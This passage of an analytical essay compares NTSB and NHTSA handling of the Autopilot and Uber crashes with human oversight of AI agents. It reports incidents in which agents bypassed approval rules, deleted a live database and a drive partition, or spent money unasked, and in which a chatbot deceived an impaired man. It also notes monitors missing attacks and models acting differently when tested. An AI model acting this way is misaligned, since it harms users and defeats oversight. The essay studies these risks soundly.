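| 2020 | Evaluate Autopilot for safety defects | Open: acceptable response |
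| 2020 | Develop standards for driver monitoring, then require carmakers to meet them | Closed: acceptable action, superseded |
| 2026 | Require driver monitoring that catches repeated short glances and phones in the line of sight | New |

The NTSB (2026) sent the new requests to the agencies in April. It also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines that include maximum speeds for these systems. It rated the work on driver monitoring as acceptable, which is surprisingly generous, since there was still no federal standard ten years after Williston. The board was probably giving NHTSA credit for its ongoing research.

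Oversight of test cars was no stricter. When Uber was testing in Tempe, NHTSA invited developers to publish safety self-assessments but did not require or evaluate them. The NTSB (2019) counted 16 published assessments, while 62 developers held permits to test in California alone. Arizona had no process for reviewing a developer's safety plans before testing began. The NTSB asked NHTSA to make the assessments mandatory and evaluate them, and asked Arizona to have experts review each application before granting a permit. California's permit system suggests that a state could have demanded more at the time, though such a system might not have caught Uber's staffing decisions.

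#### The case for waiting

NHTSA has reasons for being reluctant to write rules early. The Transportation Department's 2025 framework for automated vehicles set out to "unleash innovation by removing unnecessary regulatory barriers", according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, says he wants objective standards, so that a manufacturer can know for certain whether its vehicle complies. Such standards are hard to write while the technology is changing. If NHTSA had required steering-wheel sensors in 2017, for example, it might have locked in a method that the board now considers inadequate.

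The board had asked for a more flexible standard that would specify how well monitoring must work and leave the choice of device to the carmaker. Europe's car-safety rating programme and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety already test driver monitoring against stricter protocols, so it is hard to argue that nobody could have written a workable standard by 2026.

NHTSA has been more active in collecting data and pursuing defects. Since 2021 it has required carmakers to report serious crashes in which partial automation was on within 30 seconds of the crash. By December 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85 percent of the total. This share doesn't show that Teslas are more dangerous, because Tesla's cars report many crashes to the company automatically, while Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum and of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB. The NTSB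 concluded that the database probably misses many crashes.

The public also sees only part of what NHTSA collects. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson identified three more fatal crashes in the filings and questioned how much anyone could learn from the redacted records (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026).

#### The 2023 recall

NHTSA's largest intervention was a recall of about two million Teslas. Tesla filed it in December 2023 after discussions with the agency, which had been investigating Autopilot since 2021. In the filing, Tesla concluded that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient" in certain circumstances (quoted in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). The NTSB had reached a similar conclusion more than six years earlier, after the Williston crash.

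The remedy was a software update that enlarged the warnings on some models and suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored them, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Recalls that require a garage visit rarely reach such a high share of cars.

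It is much less clear that the update worked. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, including whether it addressed use in places Autopilot was not designed for. When the agency tested updated cars, it found no difference in when the warnings began.

So regulators did lag in making rules, but the charge is weaker for enforcement. NHTSA opened its first Autopilot investigation within two months of the Williston crash. It also eventually got nearly every affected car changed through a recall, which the NTSB has no power to do. But a recall comes after a product has been on the road for years, and in this case NHTSA itself doubted the remedy.

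### Rules and bills in late 2026

NHTSA has written a new standard for automatic emergency braking that covers situations like the two BlueCruise crashes. The NTSB found that if the Ford in Philadelphia had met the standard and kept to 45 mph, it would have had to stop in time. A rule like this makes safety depend less on the driver's attention, which may be easier to achieve than making drivers attentive.

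The agency's other plans mostly concern driverless cars. Morrison intends to set performance tests for them before the end of President Trump's term, and to remove requirements written for human drivers, such as brake pedals and mirrors, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA has also stepped up its investigation of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which the driver must still supervise. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles and could lead to another recall, according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Probe Closed by NHTSA After Software Updates*.

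The SELF DRIVE Act, the main bill in Congress on self-driving cars, applies only to Level 3 and above, where the car does all of the driving at least some of the time. The Center for Auto Safety (2026), a consumer group, testified that this would write a "Level 2 Loophole" into federal law. It argued that the bill should cover partial automation because it too needs a person who can take over within seconds. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that House members advanced the bill 12 to 11 in February and that one of its two sponsors, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her support.

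In May, the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 48 to 1 for a broader bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act (Fleet Maintenance, *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions*). Consumer Reports welcomed its provisions on misleading claims about automation. Those provisions would affect what carmakers tell drivers, while the NTSB's requests concern how the cars respond when drivers stop paying attention. The bill's supporters planned to pass it as part of a larger transportation bill, and campaigners were still petitioning Democrats in mid-November to abandon that larger bill (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*).

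## How far the lessons carry to general-purpose AI

AI safety writers now apply the lessons of these crashes to general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, including multi-step work as agents. A coding agent, for example, can edit files and run commands on its user's computer for an hour while the user does something else. The user is then in much the same position as Vasquez or a Tesla driver using Autopilot, supervising a system that seldom fails badly.

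### What writers take from the crashes

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared real accidents with a list of technical safety problems that Dario Amodei and colleagues published in 2016. They placed the Tempe and Williston crashes under "safe exploration", the problem of limiting the harm a system does while it is still learning, because Uber and Tesla were both gathering data on public roads to improve their software. In both cases, they found a safeguard that nobody was ready to use. The Tesla driver could override Autopilot at any moment, a property researchers call safe interruptibility, but he did not brake. Uber's managers could watch recordings of their safety drivers but rarely did.

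Their account of the NTSB's findings contains two errors. They call Uber's inadequate safety culture the "official cause" of the Tempe crash, but the board named the driver first and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. They also describe the Williston driver as bewildered and terrified, though the board attributed his inaction to inattention. Neither error weakens their main point that a stop control protects nobody unless someone is prepared to use it. Their broader conclusion, that investigators hardly ever trace such accidents to a technical malfunction, is harder to accept after Mountain View, where the board's statement of probable cause began with Autopilot steering the car out of its lane.

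*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report from the research organisation Rethink Priorities with funding from OpenAI, draws design lessons for AI agents from the Tempe crash. It recommends that an agent periodically check that its user is still supervising competently, and that it give the user reasonable time whenever it hands over a problem. It also says developers should tell users plainly what their role is and which safeguards are running, since Vasquez reportedly believed that an automatic braking system was on when Uber had disabled it. The report warns developers against asking for approval at the last second to avoid liability. It says an approval counts only if the user has had the time and information to understand what the agent is about to do.

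These writers are more sympathetic to Vasquez than the evidence warrants. They report her claim that she was reading work messages and doubt that she could realistically have stopped in time, although the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver probably could have. Their recommendations still hold, because a warning a fifth of a second before impact is bad design no matter who is in the seat.

Papers from 2026 use the cases more briefly. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure, including users' growing dependence on a system. One of its examples is a Tesla driver whose hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds in 37 minutes of his fatal trip, though that figure doesn't measure his attention. The paper's main finding is that what a person can see, stop and undo depends on how much an agent does between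 human checks, which the people deploying it decide. Amazon's Kiro agent, for instance, inherited an engineer's access rights, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Uber likewise removed a human check when it decided to put one person in each car, without changing the driving software's abilities.

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) treats such crashes as analogues for robots and vehicles that run on general-purpose models. It proposes an independent check between the model's proposed action and the machine that carries it out. In one example, a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second needs 0.95 metres to stop: 0.30 while it reacts, 0.45 while it brakes, and a margin of 0.20. If an obstruction leaves only 0.8 metres reliably clear, the check should block the move, however confident the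 model is. Uber's braking delay did the opposite, keeping the car moving while the software checked whether the hazard was real.

### Whether competition weakens safety

The NTSB did not mention competition in its causal findings on Tempe. The closest the record comes is Uber's statement that having one person in each car let it run more cars. Clatterbuck and colleagues, drawing on a magazine account, also mention staff who warned that the system was not ready for the road and complained that speed came before safety. None of this establishes that Uber removed the second person because a rival was ahead.

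The industry was competitive at the time. About two months before Uber began making that change, a Fortune commentary by Chopra (2017), *What's Taking So Long for Driverless Cars to Go Mainstream?*, described "a global arms race for technology and talent". This makes the inference about Uber plausible, but a description of an industry is weak evidence about one company's staffing decision.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, extend the claim to AI companies, arguing that developers prize speed because they fear losing to competitors. The symptoms they list are talk of an "AI race", rapid product cycles, and safety reviewers who cannot veto a release. But they use the Uber crash only to illustrate the moral crumple zone. Their evidence on haste comes from Chernobyl, where the Soviet leadership demanded faster reactor construction, and from the USS Scorpion, a submarine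 lost after the US Navy cut safety work from its overhaul to return it to service sooner.

Neither of those organisations was competing for customers. Boeing, whose 737 MAX is cited for the effect of business pressure on safety work, is a closer match to an AI company. Together, the cases support the more general claim that deadlines from any source reduce safety margins. If that is right, less competition among AI companies would not by itself make any of them careful.

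Self-driving also supplies counterexamples. Uber, which cut its safeguards, announced the sale of its self-driving division in 2020. Waymo, a Google spin-off in the same market, took a slower route and ended up ahead. Second Thoughts' *Human Drivers Will Kill 11 People While You Read This* casts it as the tortoise to Tesla's hare. It now gives more than half a million driverless rides a week. By Waymo's own data, its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, but in November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure.

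The contrast between Uber and Waymo is limited evidence. Uber sold its self-driving unit more than two years after the crash and may have had other motives, and Waymo had a rich parent company that could afford to wait.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a general version of this counterargument. As Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises their essay of the same name, aviation and self-driving cars show that markets can reward safety when it is clear who caused a harm and who is liable for it. Social media shows that markets can fail to do so when this is unclear. The argument's force for general-purpose AI therefore depends on how often people can trace a harm to a product. Correction may also come too late, since Arizona suspended Uber's testing only after Herzberg's death. Waiting for harm before acting would be unacceptable for an AI failure on a much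 larger scale.

### How people supervise AI agents

The claim about human oversight carries over better, because researchers can now test it on people supervising AI. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users for permission before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. That figure alone proves little, because most of the commands are harmless.

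Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6 percent of the time. The rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, as research on automation complacency would predict.

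The testers became inattentive for a different reason than Vasquez did in Tempe. Vasquez had no alert until it was too late, whereas the testers saw an alert every time, but by then they had already seen dozens that meant nothing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". Adding more warnings to an agent could therefore make its supervisor less attentive.

An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. It missed 116, and the testers caught only six of those, so human approval added little as a second layer. Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it was about to make the automated check the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, and people may take more care with their own files. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

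People pay more attention to some things an agent shows them than to others. The same company found that users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those rejections probably reflect taste more than safety, but they suggest that people review a plan more carefully than a command that comes late in a long series.

Users also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, a share that passed 40 percent by a user's 750th session. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often. They may be replacing routine approval with more selective supervision, which would be a better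 outcome than anything seen in the Tesla crashes, but the figures don't show whether users interrupt at the right moments.

The best workplace evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Output, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they go in), rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The pool of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier size, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

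As a result, the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share that received automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The typical reviewer wrote no more comments than before but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment.

Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, which counts against the assumption that less human review must quickly produce worse code. He and colleagues are cautious about this result because reverts miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. Uber's test cars had also killed nobody when the company removed the second person. A lack of visible failures is reassuring only if the measure would have included the failures that matter.

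### Where driving and general-purpose AI differ

A safety driver has seconds to act, while someone reviewing an AI agent's work may have hours. This makes human oversight more practical for agents, which can wait for a person's answer in a way that a car travelling at 44 mph can't. But an agent waits only if someone has designed it to. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. Extra time isn't enough by itself either, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even though they weren't reacting to an oncoming obstacle.

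Supervising a car is also a narrower job than supervising a general-purpose AI agent, which makes oversight of AI harder. Almost any adult can recognise a person in the road, but a user may ask an agent for code that they could not have written and cannot easily check. One of the NTSB's main remedies was to stop driving systems from working outside the conditions they were designed for. This remedy is weaker for a general-purpose model, which has no equivalent of a mapped highway. Developers can still restrict what an agent may access or spend. In one of the incidents, a journalist asked an agent to find cheap eggs and it bought a dozen for about $31.

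Many software errors are reversible, which is another advantage general-purpose AI has over automated driving. A team can restore an old version of a program, but nobody could undo the Uber crash on Mill Avenue. Some software errors are still serious and irreversible. Google's Antigravity agent, asked to clear one project's cache, deleted an entire drive partition, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Developers can let an agent take reversible steps freely and ask for the user's attention only on the few that are irreversible. A driver supervising Autopilot has to pay attention the whole time, because an irreversible error could happen at any moment.

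Harms from general-purpose AI may be harder to see than car crashes. Wang and colleagues include the case of a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment who died while travelling to meet a chatbot that had told him it was real. This case weakens the contrast that IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* draws between a language model that gives someone nonsense and a self-driving car that can kill them. Other harms build up without any single event to investigate. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that agents which take more risks than people do could push up prices and force cautious people to take more risks to keep up, much as fast traffic pressures slow drivers. Such harms give little basis for the liability and public outrage that worked against Uber within days.

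Driving safety can also be measured per mile, although it takes a great many miles. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. If a fleet of cars were exactly that dangerous, its chance of covering *N* million miles without a death would be e^(−0.012*N*), which falls to 5 percent only at about 250 million miles. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, points to a 2016 paper on this problem that argued for other measures besides side-by-side comparison. Injury crashes are more common than deaths, so their rate can be estimated from fewer miles.

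General-purpose AI has no unit comparable to the mile for measuring failure rates. An agent might spend an hour renaming files or changing a payment system, and an average over both would describe neither. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that their counts cannot show how often agents fail. Developers have detailed logs, so they could measure failure rates for particular kinds of task, but outsiders would depend on developers for the figures, much as they depend on Tesla for its mileage.

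Probably the most hopeful difference is that AI can help to supervise AI. Tempe offers a precedent, since Volvo's braking system could have been an independent check if Uber had left it running. Such a check is more useful when it fails in different circumstances from the system it monitors. Volvo's system had its own radar and came from another company, but an AI monitor may share training methods, and therefore blind spots, with the agent it monitors. It can also miss deliberate attacks. Even after outside testers helped Anthropic strengthen its automated check, it missed 7 percent of the synthetic attacks they had designed to defeat it.

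Testing before release is also less reliable, because a model that detects signs of a test may behave differently than it would in use.

Finally, no standing agency investigates AI failures the way the NTSB investigates crashes. Wang and colleagues had to rely on two public databases built largely from media reports. One had 20 entries with "agent" in the title and the other had 16, but only six incidents appeared in both. The entries were weakest on the interaction between the person and the system, which the Tempe investigators reconstructed to a fraction of a second. A comparable account of an AI failure would need the agent's logs, the requests its user saw and the developer's internal policies, and outsiders can rarely get all three.
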